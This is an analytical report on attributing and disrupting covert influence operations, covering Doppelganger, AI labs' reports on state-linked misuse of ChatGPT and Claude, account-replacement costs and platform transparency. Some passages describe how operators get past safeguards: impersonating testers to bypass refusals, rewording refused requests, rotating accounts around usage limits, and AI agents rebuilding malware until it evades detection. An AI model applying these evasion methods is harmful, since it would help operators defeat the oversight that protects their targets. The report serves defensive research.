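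Saying that an operation acts for a state can mean anything from official tolerance to direct command. Jason Healey, a researcher on cyber conflict, devised a ten-stage scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. Stamos applied it to the 2016 US election. He called the theft and leaking of emails by Russian military intelligence "state-integrated", and thought that most observers placed the IRA's work somewhere between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered". The evidence that an influence operation would need at each stage is the subject of a chapter by Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*. The main stages are:

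| Stage | The state's role | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| State-encouraged | Encourages outsiders as a matter of policy | Officials repeat the operation's claims, which serve the state's goals |
| State-shaped | Gives outsiders some support | Informal contacts with officials; the operation's claims change as the state's do |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates outsiders, often secretly | Contracts, shared information or technical help |
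| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to act on its behalf | Direct command, with substantial technical or financial support |
| State-executed or state-integrated | Uses its own staff and resources | Direct government control of the people and infrastructure |

Content and public behavior can support only the upper rows. The lower ones require contracts, payments or orders, which outsiders rarely see.

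Investigators also need to say how sure they are. Microsoft uses the same three levels of confidence as the US intelligence agencies. High confidence generally means good information supports a solid judgment, which may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

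These labels mean different things on different scales. In a comparison by Smith and colleagues, a score of 60 to 79 out of 100 is "medium" in STIX, a common format for exchanging threat data, but "high confidence" on the scale they ascribe to Microsoft. Microsoft's own paper gives no numbers. Smith and colleagues conclude that defining each level matters more than the choice of scale. They also recommend giving a range when confidence varies within a network, since a government's official account is much easier to attribute than the anonymous accounts that repost it.

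### How platforms revised their attributions

In January 2018 Twitter (2018) reported it had identified 3,841 accounts linked to the IRA. In a footnote added in February 2019, it said it had misidentified 228 of them as Russian and now associated them more confidently with Venezuela. François and douek note that Twitter's head of site integrity, Yoel Roth, credited an independent researcher with pointing out the initial inconsistency.

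Twitter wrongly linked the 228 accounts to the IRA partly because both sets of accounts had signed up using the same relatively obscure provider of internet phone service, company officials explained in a Bloomberg story republished as The Moscow Times' *Twitter Says Troll Accounts Linked to Russia Were Actually Venezuelan, Revises Data* (2019). A rare provider is better evidence of a link than a common one, but two unrelated groups can both want cheap phone numbers that are hard to trace. Even so, the 228 accounts may well have been connected to one another.

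The misattributed accounts made up only 6% of the list, but they were very active. Most came online in mid-2017, and they made it look as if the IRA had tweeted far more in 2017 than during the election. The Senate Intelligence Committee displayed a chart of this surge at a hearing in August 2018. Bloomberg reported that month that stories copied from one partisan website made up as much as 95% of the IRA's English-language activity on Twitter in October 2017. Bloomberg News' *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) acknowledged that the correction invalidated central parts of that article.

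Meta took seven years to reach its current attribution of an Iranian operation that researchers call Endless Mayfly. In 2018 it removed part of the operation, known as Liberty Front Press, and it kept finding related networks. In December 2025 Meta attributed the whole operation to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), a propaganda group that the United States has sanctioned as an arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

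Much of the evidence came from the operation's websites. They had relied for years on a small Iranian hosting company and a limited range of internet addresses. In early 2024 many of them moved to new addresses at the same time, apparently to avoid tracking, which made their connection more obvious. Recent sites also shared analytics tags, plugins and an unusual style of page footer. When Meta searched the public web for that combination, it found an Iranian web designer who had operated a core part of the 2018 network. This linked the 2018 network to websites aimed at the 2024 US election.

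This is strong evidence that the networks were related and that people in Iran ran them. It is much harder to explain away than a shared phone provider, because several independent traces lead to the same person, who was already known from the earlier network. The published account is less clear about what connects the designer to IUVM. Meta cites multiple lines of evidence from its own investigations and public sources, but most of the details it gives concern the links among the websites.

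### What conversations with a model add

AI labs can also use the working documents users give a model, the language of their prompts and anything they mention about their employers. This evidence can be very specific but is not always reliable.

The language of a prompt suggests what the user speaks but doesn't show where they live. Working hours, which Pamment and Smith list among the behavioral evidence researchers use, narrow the location only somewhat. Moscow shares a time zone with Istanbul and Nairobi, and with Tel Aviv in summer. An automated script can also run at any hour. A document with an official letterhead may identify an institution, but the user could have forged or stolen it. A user may also name their employer, which is the most direct of these clues but the easiest to invent.

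#### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's August 2026 report on the fake institute with a "sovereignty" index leaves much uncertain about who was responsible. There is good evidence that the ChatGPT users were connected to the institute. Posts they generated appeared on social media accounts with its name and logo, so they either controlled those accounts or worked with someone who did. It is less certain that they also ran the website, because OpenAI's models had not written its articles.

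OpenAI judged that the ChatGPT accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. The users wrote their prompts in Russian. They also used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. But VPN use does not reveal which location a user is hiding, and OpenAI does not explain how it distinguished users in Russia from Russian speakers elsewhere.

OpenAI's most memorable clue came from the website, where an article about German politics mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of socialists, liberals and greens a "traffic-light coalition", after the parties' colors. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and an English or German speaker would be very unlikely to use it. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated the article from a Slavic original. This is persuasive evidence of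 the author's language, but Israel, where the institute claimed to be based, also has many Russian speakers. And because ChatGPT did not write the article, the clue is evidence about the ChatGPT users only to the extent that they worked with the people who wrote for the website.

The report names no organization or client, but there is contextual evidence of Russian interests. The index favored Russia, and one user wrote German posts that criticized Ukraine and called for better relations with Moscow. Another user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. The summaries may have been for a manager or client, or for the user's own use.

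OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine how they were related to the institute or to the operators in Russia. They could have been organizers, paid representatives or people who believed the institute was genuine. OpenAI was right to leave this open, but it was less careful elsewhere. The report's title describes a campaign "from Russia", and a later passage refers to users "in Russia" without the qualifier "very likely".

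#### Three Iranian institutions

Anthropic went much further in attributing the case it calls GTG-34001, which covers three Claude accounts. It judged that their users were working within or on behalf of three Iranian institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), part of the culture ministry; the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a northeastern province; and the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

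The users had hidden their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, because Claude is not available in Iran, but in their conversations they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles. They had a practical reason, since a model cannot write a good plan for a ministry unless the user names the ministry. The ICCO user produced documents with official branding, including a nine-part plan for influence abroad and arrangements for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader.

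Anthropic also used evidence beyond these statements. Public sources corroborated the roles of the people leading the provincial office's "command room", which operated from a seminary in Mashhad. For the Bina Observatory, public sources and technical data from the account pointed to a director-level official. An impostor could copy an official's name from a website, but would find it harder to make the account's technical data match.

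The connection among the three accounts is less clear. All three users tied their work to the same state doctrine, "explanatory jihad", which treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. But institutions across the Iranian state can follow the same doctrine without coordinating their campaigns. Anthropic sometimes refers to "the network" and gives the three operations a single Breakout Scale rating, but it does not describe any shared accounts or joint tasks.

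The link to the state is short because all three institutions are state-aligned, but a user could still have been acting without orders. Healey's scale has a separate stage for operations by officials without their government's approval, and a chat log may not show who approved a plan. The Bina user also wrote messages in the voice of an IRGC spokesperson. The IRGC may have requested them, but the user could also have been drafting proposals or imitating the IRGC's style.

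Anthropic gives no confidence level for this attribution. In another case in the same report, it had "high confidence" that four users had shared Claude's output with Russian state media. In a third, it found that at least four people behind a campaign against the Iranian government worked for media outlets of an exiled opposition group. References to committees and the group's leadership made central direction likely, but Anthropic could not verify the extent of control. These attributions would be easier to compare if every case used the same confidence scale.

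### False flags, contractors and private evidence

People misrepresent themselves to chatbots for ordinary reasons. A hacker may claim to be a security tester to get past a refusal, and a novelist may write as a propaganda official. An operator who expects a lab to publish its findings could also pretend to work for a rival government. Other operators may want attention. François and douek describe an Internet Research Agency campaign around the 2018 US midterms that seemed designed to be exposed, in which the agency boasted that it controlled the vote. If AI labs take users' descriptions of themselves at face value, an operator could make a similar boast with only a few prompts.

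Investigators can guard against impostors by giving more weight to evidence that would be hard to fake. As Stamos's point about stolen documents suggests, knowledge of something secret is stronger evidence than knowledge of something public. In the Russian state media case, at least one piece of text written with Claude was later broadcast. An impostor could claim to work for the broadcaster but would find it very hard to get a script on air. Months of mundane work that fits an institution's schedule would also be more convincing than a single claim to work there.

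Some older clues are becoming less useful. Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind a hacking operation, because AI lets individuals do work that once required a state's resources. Translation errors, another clue, will probably become rarer. The *svetofor* mistake appeared in text that did not come from ChatGPT, and a current model would have been much less likely to make it.

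Contractors create a different problem because even an honest one may not know who the client is. Meta found freelancers in several African countries running Pages that promoted Russian interests, and in most cases it had no evidence that they knew of any Russian backing. They worked independently on Facebook but ran the same or nearly the same ads, often within two days of one another, and disguised words in the same way, such as "fr@nce". Meta inferred that a central source was probably instructing them through channels it could not see. A lab might see only one freelancer's requests for ads.

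In Kenya, a Claude user who wrote batches of 50 tweets supporting the government had used the same method to advertise retail brands. Anthropic thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but did not identify an organization behind it. In such cases, political content is weak evidence of who the client is, because a marketer may write whatever a customer orders.

Outsiders are also less able to catch a lab's mistakes than a platform's, and even platform attributions are hard to check. Of the 59 research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, and 10 added evidence to an existing one. Many of the reports relied on conclusions that platforms had drawn from private data. In one case, the analysis firm Graphika could not independently verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence.

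Twitter's accounts and posts were at least public, and the company published data on them, so outsiders could look for inconsistencies. Nobody outside a lab can search its users' conversations. Readers of the Burke Institute report can check the copied articles and the strange translation, but not the Russian prompts. In the Iranian case, the most important evidence was in the chats.

### What to publish with an attribution

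A lab should give a confidence level for each claim in an attribution, because a single label for the whole case hides which claims are weaker. In the Burke Institute case, it could state separately how sure it was that the ChatGPT users controlled the social media accounts, that they ran the website and that they were in Russia, and say that it had not identified a client. The lab should publish definitions of its confidence levels and keep the qualifications in its headlines.

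A lab should also identify the type of evidence behind each claim. Operators could learn from too much detail, as Stamos expected the IRA to do after Facebook named it, and private conversations may contain information about other people. But a lab could disclose that an attribution rests on users' statements, technical data and public records without reproducing them. Smith and colleagues suggest using their framework this way, so that readers know what kind of evidence they are being asked to trust.

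The alternatives that investigators considered are just as important. Palmertz warns that analysts who expect foreign interference are prone to confirmation bias and may draw strong conclusions from weak signals. Having investigators explain why they rejected a false flag, a contractor working for a different client or an employee acting alone would make them confront those possibilities and let outsiders with relevant knowledge object.

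A lab needs a public record of corrections. Twitter wrongly included 228 accounts in its IRA dataset, then marked the mistake on the original post and removed the accounts. By then, journalists and a Senate committee had used the data, and researchers at Clemson University had to revise their own database. The lab should therefore date each correction, explain which claim has changed and why, and send it to everyone who received the original threat indicators.

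## What happens after accounts are removed

A takedown interrupts an operation by stopping the removed accounts from posting. Companies also hope that replacing the accounts will take the operators time and money, that publicity will make their methods easier to recognize, and that the prospect of both will deter them or others from trying again. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), for example, presents public reporting as a way to hold operators accountable and help governments raise the "real-world costs" they face. Whether any of this happens depends on what the operators do next, which a company sees only if they return to its own service.

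The Russian operation Doppelganger is the best-documented case, because several research groups have followed it since 2022 and its operators' files leaked.

### Doppelganger, 2022 to 2026

Doppelganger began by forging the websites of real news organizations and buying Facebook ads to bring readers to them. Meta and the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed it in September 2022. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger hub* names the operators as two Russian companies, Struktura and the Social Design Agency (SDA). By the end of 2022, Meta had removed 703 Pages and disclosed that the operation had spent at least $105,000 on ads.

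In 2024 an anonymous source gave thousands of SDA files to the newspapers Süddeutsche Zeitung and Delfi Estonia. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) analyzed them in *Influence by Design*. Screenshots of the agency's Facebook ad accounts from May to July 2022 show at least 170 fake accounts, which paid about $48,000 for 15.2 million ad views and 74,000 clicks. The researchers identified 72 of the Pages involved, all of which were inactive by November 2024.

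The operation had long since replaced them. The researchers had more than 8,000 further ads from August 2023 to October 2024. Their estimates, which assume that prices stayed at their 2022 level, work out at about $26,000 a month in ad spending in late 2023, $29,000 in early 2024 and $32,000 from April to July. The European Union had sanctioned the SDA in July 2023 and the United States did so in March 2024, so neither takedowns nor sanctions had deterred the operation.

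AI Forensics' *No Embargo in Sight* reached a similar conclusion from outside Meta. Between August 2023 and March 2024, it found 3,826 of the operation's ads in France and Germany, with a combined reach of 38 million accounts, counting an account once for each ad it saw. Meta had moderated fewer than 20% of the ads, and activity did not decline over time. These findings seem to conflict with DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024), which found that the ads and Pages typically disappeared from Meta's platform within a day. But AI Forensics' moderation figure appears to count ads that Meta flagged as political, so it may leave out some that disappeared along with their Pages. The ads also reached about 10,000 accounts each on average, which may not take much longer than a day.

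By the summer of 2024, the operators had noticed the effect of Meta's defenses. According to the minutes of an SDA meeting that June, political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, though "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. The staff discussed using images without links, mixing in harmless subjects such as cats, and working out how much politics an ad could contain. The minutes are better evidence than Meta's own assurances, because the staff had little reason to exaggerate Meta's success to one another. They also fit what Meta saw by the end of 2024, when the operation was mostly running large numbers of images with a few words of text and no link, which Meta calls "memes to nowhere". These ads can still annoy or persuade people, but can't bring them to a forged newspaper.

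The operation met less resistance on other services. Alliance4Europe reported its posts to X in July 2024, when 623 were still online, according to the group's paper *Fool Me Once*. More than five weeks later, X had suspended only one of the accounts behind them. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) reports that videos from Undercut, a parallel operation also attributed to the SDA and other sanctioned Russian companies, appeared on smaller sites such as 9gag. The operators therefore still had other ways to reach people after losing Facebook ads in Germany, but this does not prove that pressure from Meta drove them elsewhere, since they had used several platforms for years.

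In late January 2026, Doppelganger's daily activity on Meta's platforms suddenly stopped for more than a month. It returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. The ads accused the opposition Tisza party of shadowy deals with Brussels, and Meta says it detected and removed them before the vote. In late May the operation resumed targeting France and Germany but not Israel, previously one of its main targets. Meta does not explain the pause. The change of country suggests a client's priorities may have mattered as much as enforcement.

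Meanwhile, the organizations behind Doppelganger had started several smaller campaigns. The SDA ran 21 accounts and Pages posing as local news brands for readers in the EU and Ukraine. ANO Dialog, a nonprofit that the Moscow city government founded in 2019, was behind the network that Meta removed before Armenia's election. It also worked with a Russian public relations firm on a larger network aimed at Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. Its operators asked people leading survey questions and then advertised the answers as statistics. Dialog and Doppelganger had used the same contractor.

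Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) concludes from cases like these that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". It also claims that steady pressure degrades the quality of Doppelganger's campaigns and reduces their reach. These claims can both be true, because an operation can survive in a worse form, as the memes to nowhere show. The newer campaigns fit the second claim less well. They used invented news brands, personas and research institutes, and Meta describes their targeting as more fluid and their material as more varied. Their operators seem to have decided that bulk advertising was no longer worth much and tried something more careful. Meta also claims to have reduced the campaigns' reach across "the broader internet", although it cannot see most of it.

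Exposure also had a mixed effect. Publicity can embarrass an operator who needs to stay hidden, but a contractor can show it to a client as proof of performance. In September 2023 the SDA's monitoring team was collecting foreign coverage of Doppelganger for a report showcasing the agency's work. In another internal document, the agency used Meta's published misinformation figures and the output of European fact-checkers to argue that the project had succeeded in France and Germany and should expand to Italy and Spain.

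### How often operators return

Few studies measure how many removed accounts come back. In *Information Operations in Turkey*, Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021) looked for replacements for a network of 7,340 accounts that Twitter had linked to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP, and whose removal it announced in June 2020. They started with 13 live accounts that closely resembled the network and had interacted with it. From those accounts' followers and the accounts they followed, they kept the 7,973 created in 2020. They compared usernames, profiles and contacts with those of the removed accounts and found 169 that were probably direct replacements.

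That is only 2.3% of the removed network, but the true figure is probably higher, because the method finds only new accounts with names similar to the old ones. The larger collection overcounts, since it must include some genuine AKP supporters. Twitter had suspended 31% of it by December 2021. The same name comparison found 151 replacements between two batches of Chinese accounts that Twitter had removed, but only three between two Russian batches. The Russians may have returned less often, or they may have chosen new names that were harder to match.

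Some of the Turkish operators had prepared for removal by keeping backup accounts and advertising them in their profiles. In January 2020, when many of the old accounts posted for the last time, they reposted the backup accounts or urged their followers to follow them. An operator who does this in time keeps part of the audience, which is usually the hardest thing to replace.

Advertisers can return much faster. In *The Enforcement Gap*, Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) followed four Facebook pages that advertised AI-generated videos in one Hungarian constituency before the April 2026 election. Meta had already banned political ads throughout the EU. Nobody has identified the operators, and the researchers do not connect them with Doppelganger. One page ran 121 ads for five videos. Of the 116 ads that followed the first for each video, 111 started within a day of an earlier ad ending.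 The page had at least one ad running every day for 50 days.

This 96% is not quite a return rate, because Meta's public ad archive does not always show whether the company removed an ad or the ad expired. In a clearer case from the same constituency, Meta had removed ten ads for a video about a soldier's death by February 28, citing its ban on political advertising. That day, a page created the day before began advertising the same video. Its ad ran until March 24 and reached 76,831 accounts, in a constituency of about 76,000 voters. Meta apparently treated each ad as a new case and did not connect the two pages. Voltsichina and colleagues describe the effect of Meta's enforcement as "a running cost rather than as a barrier".

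Fraud follows a similar pattern. The Star's *Deepfake political scam ads surge on Meta platforms, watchdog says* (2025) reports that the Tech Transparency Project identified 63 scam advertisers. Meta had removed ads from all of them in the previous year, but nearly half were still advertising.

Bans seem to work better on people who are not paid to come back. Research on ban evasion mostly concerns ordinary users. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) summarizes studies in which a large fraction of banned users left the platform, while a few returned and continued. People whom Twitter had banned for toxic behavior became more active on Gab, a smaller network, but lost their audience. That loss penalizes someone who mainly wanted an audience, but it may matter little to an employee with a quota of posts.

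### What a new account costs

An operation that wants to keep N accounts running must spend about N × c / L a day, where c is the cost of replacing one account and L is how many days an account lasts. Platforms can raise that spending by removing accounts faster, which reduces L, or by adding obstacles such as phone checks, which increases c.

Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number, and a large gray market sells these verifications. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of their prices. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X. Prices varied more by country, from $0.08 in Russia to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buying one requires photo ID. The US price was $0.26. In the researchers' tests with US Facebook accounts,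 one large provider's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

Suppose an operation needs 100 accounts and has to pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones:

| Price of a verification | Share that work | Account lifetime | Daily cost of 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 (US average) | 90% | 30 days | about $1 |
| $0.26 | 90% | 1 day | $29 |
| $0.26 | 21% | 1 day | $124 |
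| $4.93 (Japan average) | 90% | 1 day | $548 |

Even $124 a day is small compared with the roughly $1,000 a day that the SDA seems to have spent on ads in the spring of 2024. Labor, which automation reduces, may matter more. If someone earning $8 an hour needs 15 minutes to set up each account, that adds $2 per account, and the total in the second row rises from $29 to $229.

For an advertiser, an account's lifetime is best measured in ad views. The SDA paid about $3.22 per thousand views in 2022. If replacing an account costs $2.29, including labor, and each account gets 10,000 views before removal, replacement adds only $0.23 per thousand views. If the platform stops each account after 100 views, replacement adds $22.90, bringing the total to about eight times what the SDA paid. A platform that blocks ads before they run therefore raises an operation's costs far more than one that removes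 them the next day.

However, money can't easily replace the time it takes to build a credible account. A new account looks suspicious, and one with no history or friends is less convincing. That is probably why someone in Pakistan mass-produced the 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that Meta removed. The accounts appeared in bursts, many with Hindi names that no native speaker would use, and Meta thinks one group may have been creating them for another to use. At $0.08 each, phone verification for all of them would have cost about $46,000. A buyer of such accounts doesn't have to wait for them to age, so losing a few is less of a setback. Removing the accounts before anyone buys them could hurt many customers at once.

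An operation can lose most of its accounts without failing. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X and found that X had suspended 97% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions. The figures suggest vigorous enforcement, but also that somebody was able to keep making accounts by the hundred thousand. How long each account lasted would be a better measure of the damage to the operation than how many X eventually suspended.

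Governments can raise the price of phone numbers, but other countries may get the benefit. Before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account with a local number rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The Cambridge researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, probably because an operation can use accounts registered in any country there. Strict SIM rules in Japan therefore do little to stop someone from posting in Japanese from a Facebook account registered with a British number.

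The effect of detecting hacking tools also depends on how easily attackers can replace them, and AI is already making that easier. The group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence gathering had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. In the past, a new detection could slow attackers for a while because someone had to write new tools. Detection achieves much less when AI agents can do that work with almost no effort from the attackers.

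### What operators lose at a lab

When a social platform removes an account, the operator loses its followers and history. When a lab bans a model account, the operator loses some saved conversations and perhaps a subscription, but the instructions that make the account useful are often stored elsewhere. For example, an operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran an AI persona on a private platform, with a file of standing orders that guided Claude through hundreds of sessions. Someone with such a file could probably connect it to another company's model with little work.

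The Bangladeshi operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54006 treated accounts as disposable. Its single operator used 29 accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. The operator worked in fixed batches, about 100 in total, or three or four per account. Anthropic says the operator rotated accounts to get around both usage limits and detection, so not every change of account followed a ban.

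Anthropic expects the operator to try again and has built detections around the operation's behavior to catch new accounts. This is Anthropic's equivalent of Meta's defenses against Doppelganger. Focusing on behavior is the right approach because the operator's script and habits are harder to replace than an email address. But a ban could not remove what Claude had already written. The operator used another script to schedule YouTube videos at least a month ahead, so only the platforms could stop the videos already scheduled.

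ChatGPT's refusal to help seems to have changed very little in the case that OpenAI named "cyber special operations", after the operators' own term. The user had asked for help with an October 2025 plan against Sanae Takaichi that had six lines of attack, including complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents. The same user later brought back a status report that covered five of the six. It left out only Inner Mongolia, the subject on which Takaichi had angered Beijing in the first place.

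The operators had alternatives to ChatGPT. The user's documents mention the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operation's own computers, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had produced the public posts. Losing ChatGPT may have made the operators' writing less polished. Their first Japanese hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont", was awkward, and a more idiomatic version appeared in November. The platforms probably did more harm to the campaign. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

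Operators also move between labs, or use several from the start. Anthropic found its Kenyan case after OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service. Neither company has said whether the person turned to Claude because of a ban, which would be displacement, or had been using both models all along.

### The responses open to a lab

Refusals and bans are the most familiar responses, but a lab has others:

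| Response | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Withholds help with one request | The user can reword it or ask another model |
| Ban | Ends all help to that account | The user may open another, and the lab loses sight of them |
| Quiet observation | Reveals plans, associates and other accounts | The lab may go on helping the operation |
| Degraded access | Slows or limits use without closing the account | Innocent users get a worse service and may not know why |
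| Identity checks | Raise the cost of every new account | Honest users bear most of the burden |
| Referral to police | Can lead to arrests | Useless if the operator's own government is behind the operation |

A model can refuse a request without anyone having to decide who the user is, but refusals alone are weak against a persistent user. When Claude recognized one document as material for political defamation, the Malaysian operation's developer negotiated milder wording and went on building the same system. Operators can even learn from a refusal which words to avoid. Still, a user who keeps rewording a refused request is a useful lead for investigators.

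Degraded access could mean slower replies, a cap on volume or a weaker model. Caps may not work well, because the operator in the Bangladeshi case responded to usage limits by opening more accounts. Secretly making the answers worse might waste an operator's time for longer. But a lab's classifiers will also flag students, journalists and security testers, who could rely on bad answers without knowing there was a decision to appeal. A disclosed limit on automated bulk use would be fairer and easier to defend.

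Identity checks work only as well as they are enforced. Meta required political advertisers in the EU to prove their identity, but the SDA did not declare its ads as political. Bouchaud and colleagues found ads whose declared beneficiary was a single full stop or the word "Fake". The Iranian users whom Anthropic banned had verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. Checking a government document would be a bigger obstacle, as Japanese prices suggest, but it would also exclude people who have good reason not to identify themselves, including the dissidents these operations target. A lab could limit the burden by requiring documents only for high-volume access. Under that rule, the Bangladeshi operator would have needed 29 sets of documents.

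Referral to police targets the people behind the accounts, who are harder to replace. Intelligence that Meta shared during a joint operation in May 2026 contributed to 63 arrests connected to scam centers, although Meta also reports signs that such centers are moving to new countries. Law enforcement is less effective against state employees. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of running a very similar harassment campaign against dissidents, but "cyber special operations" continued.

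### Banning at once or watching first

The strongest reason to ban operators at once is that the lab would otherwise be helping them hurt people. In the Indonesian dating scam, the operators' records suggested they were dealing with hundreds of men at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. Watching the operators for another week could have cost their targets a great deal. Hackers may leave even less time. One intruder in Anthropic's report went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

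Observation also means that employees keep reading someone's private conversations on a suspicion that may be wrong. A lab that is always waiting for better intelligence can find a reason to postpone any ban, especially when the user pays.

However, an operator whose accounts are banned learns that the lab has noticed the operation. If investigators have found only 10 of its 29 accounts and ban those, the operator can compare them with the remaining 19 to guess how investigators found the 10.

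The Takaichi case shows how much a lab might learn by waiting to ban a user. If OpenAI had banned the user on the day of the refusal, it would never have seen the status report. The hashtag in that report led investigators to memes on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, and through one X account to earlier attacks on a Chinese dissident and a human rights group. OpenAI has not said when it banned the user or whether it kept the account open on purpose, so it may have seen the report by luck.

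The drawback of gaining that knowledge was that ChatGPT was editing reports for a program that, according to the user, had spread a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone for a dissident who was still alive. Editing an official's reports probably did not make the harassment worse, but drafting the obituary would have contributed to it.

Labs should ban accounts immediately when an operation has identifiable victims, as in fraud, hacking and the surveillance of individuals, or when the model's help is important to the operation. For a propaganda campaign with almost no audience, a short period of observation can be more useful than an immediate ban, as long as the model keeps refusing harmful requests. The lab should set an end date at the start and have someone outside the investigation approve any extension. When observation ends, it should ban all of the operation's known accounts on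 the same day.

### Where open-weight models leave these choices

None of these responses works on an open-weight model that runs on the operator's own computer. The model's developer cannot ban anyone, slow them down, ask for their documents or read their status reports. The developer can train the model to refuse, but users can often undo that training.

This also affects how strict a lab should be with its own service. If it makes access harder, the operators most likely to leave are the well-resourced ones, who have the staff and hardware to run a model themselves, and the lab then learns nothing more about them. A lone operator in rural Bangladesh would find it harder to run a model. Switching models may do little harm to the quality of short political comments, because they do not require the best model available. It would be a greater setback for a hacking group that depends on the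 most capable models.

The Chinese operators still used ChatGPT even though they had DeepSeek and Qwen. Perhaps it wrote better reports, or perhaps one official just found it convenient. As long as such operators prefer a commercial service for some of their work, labs will continue to see parts of operations that they cannot stop. Platforms can still catch propaganda from a local model once someone posts it, but labs and platforms may never notice a hacker who works entirely with such a model.

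## What companies publish and what they leave out

Much of what the public knows about covert influence operations comes from the companies that removed them. These companies choose which operations to describe, how much detail to give and when to publish, and outsiders can rarely check those choices. The platforms that began reporting after 2016 settled on four different formats, which François and douek compared as they stood in August 2021:

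| Company | Its term | Frequency | What it published | Campaigns disclosed by August 31, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Coordinated inauthentic behavior | Monthly | Short case reports with account totals and some sample posts; data for selected researchers | 157 |
| Google | Coordinated influence operation campaigns | Quarterly, with monthly updates | A sentence or two per campaign and the number of accounts or channels | 65 |
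| Twitter | Information operations | Irregular | A public archive of accounts and posts from state-linked operations | 38 |
| Reddit | Suspected manipulation | Quarterly | Highlights in a security post, usually with account names; staff answered users' questions | 3 |

Twitter's archive gave outsiders the most material to study. The public version replaced identifying details with codes, and researchers could ask for the originals. Most of the tests of detection methods described earlier required this data. Google's bulletin contained almost nothing that outsiders could check. One entry describes a campaign only as posting in Arabic about the Syrian civil war and criticizing US foreign policy. Facebook let research groups such as Graphika examine some networks before it removed them, and those groups then published longer reports. None of the companies explained how it chose its research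 partners.

The totals do not mean that Facebook had four times as many operations as Twitter, because the companies were counting different things.

### One network, several labels

Facebook counted any network that relied on fake accounts, whoever ran it. Twitter's archive included only operations the company could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. Twitter would suspend a political consultant's fake accounts but leave them out of the archive. Google had never published a precise definition of what it counted.

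These differences kept US-based operations out of some companies' reports. In 2020 Facebook disclosed one US network linked to Roger Stone, an associate of President Trump, and another linked to Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organization. Both networks had also used other platforms. Twitter's archive left them out because they had no link to a state, and Google's bulletin left them out without explanation. By October 2021, neither company's reports included any of the US-based networks that Facebook had disclosed. Someone who read only those reports could have concluded that Americans were targets of covert influence operations but didn't run any themselves.

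Foreign operations could also go unreported if they did not fit a company's definition. Spamouflage, the Chinese network that Ben Nimmo named in 2019, hid a small amount of political material among large quantities of spam. Google listed it in its bulletin, and Twitter put its accounts in the archive even though the industry had not agreed that a state was behind them. Facebook's monthly reports did not mention it. Meta did not publish a full account until August 2023, when it announced that it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and linked the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta called it the largest known cross-platform operation of its kind.

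The label a platform gives a network determines what the public learns about it. When a platform removes a network as an influence operation, it usually describes the case, but if it removes the same network as spam, it only adds the accounts to a total that may run to many millions. François and douek call this drop in disclosure a "transparency cliff". Many networks fit both labels, and companies do not reveal how they choose between them. An automated spam filter may also remove a network before any investigator looks at it.

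Companies have a reason to use the spam label if they want to avoid questions, and to find more influence operations if they want credit for vigilance. After the 2020 US election, platforms won praise for catching more networks and doing so sooner. But nobody outside the companies knew how many networks there had been, or whether the companies had begun to apply the "influence operation" label more freely.

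Disclosure also attracts blame, so as long as reporting is voluntary, a company can protect its reputation by saying less. When Facebook and Twitter banned accounts connected with the Turning Point USA network, critics asked why they had not acted sooner. Google did not reveal whether it had investigated, and escaped criticism. TikTok had adopted Facebook's term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" by 2021 but published no reports about the networks it removed.

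### Politically awkward cases

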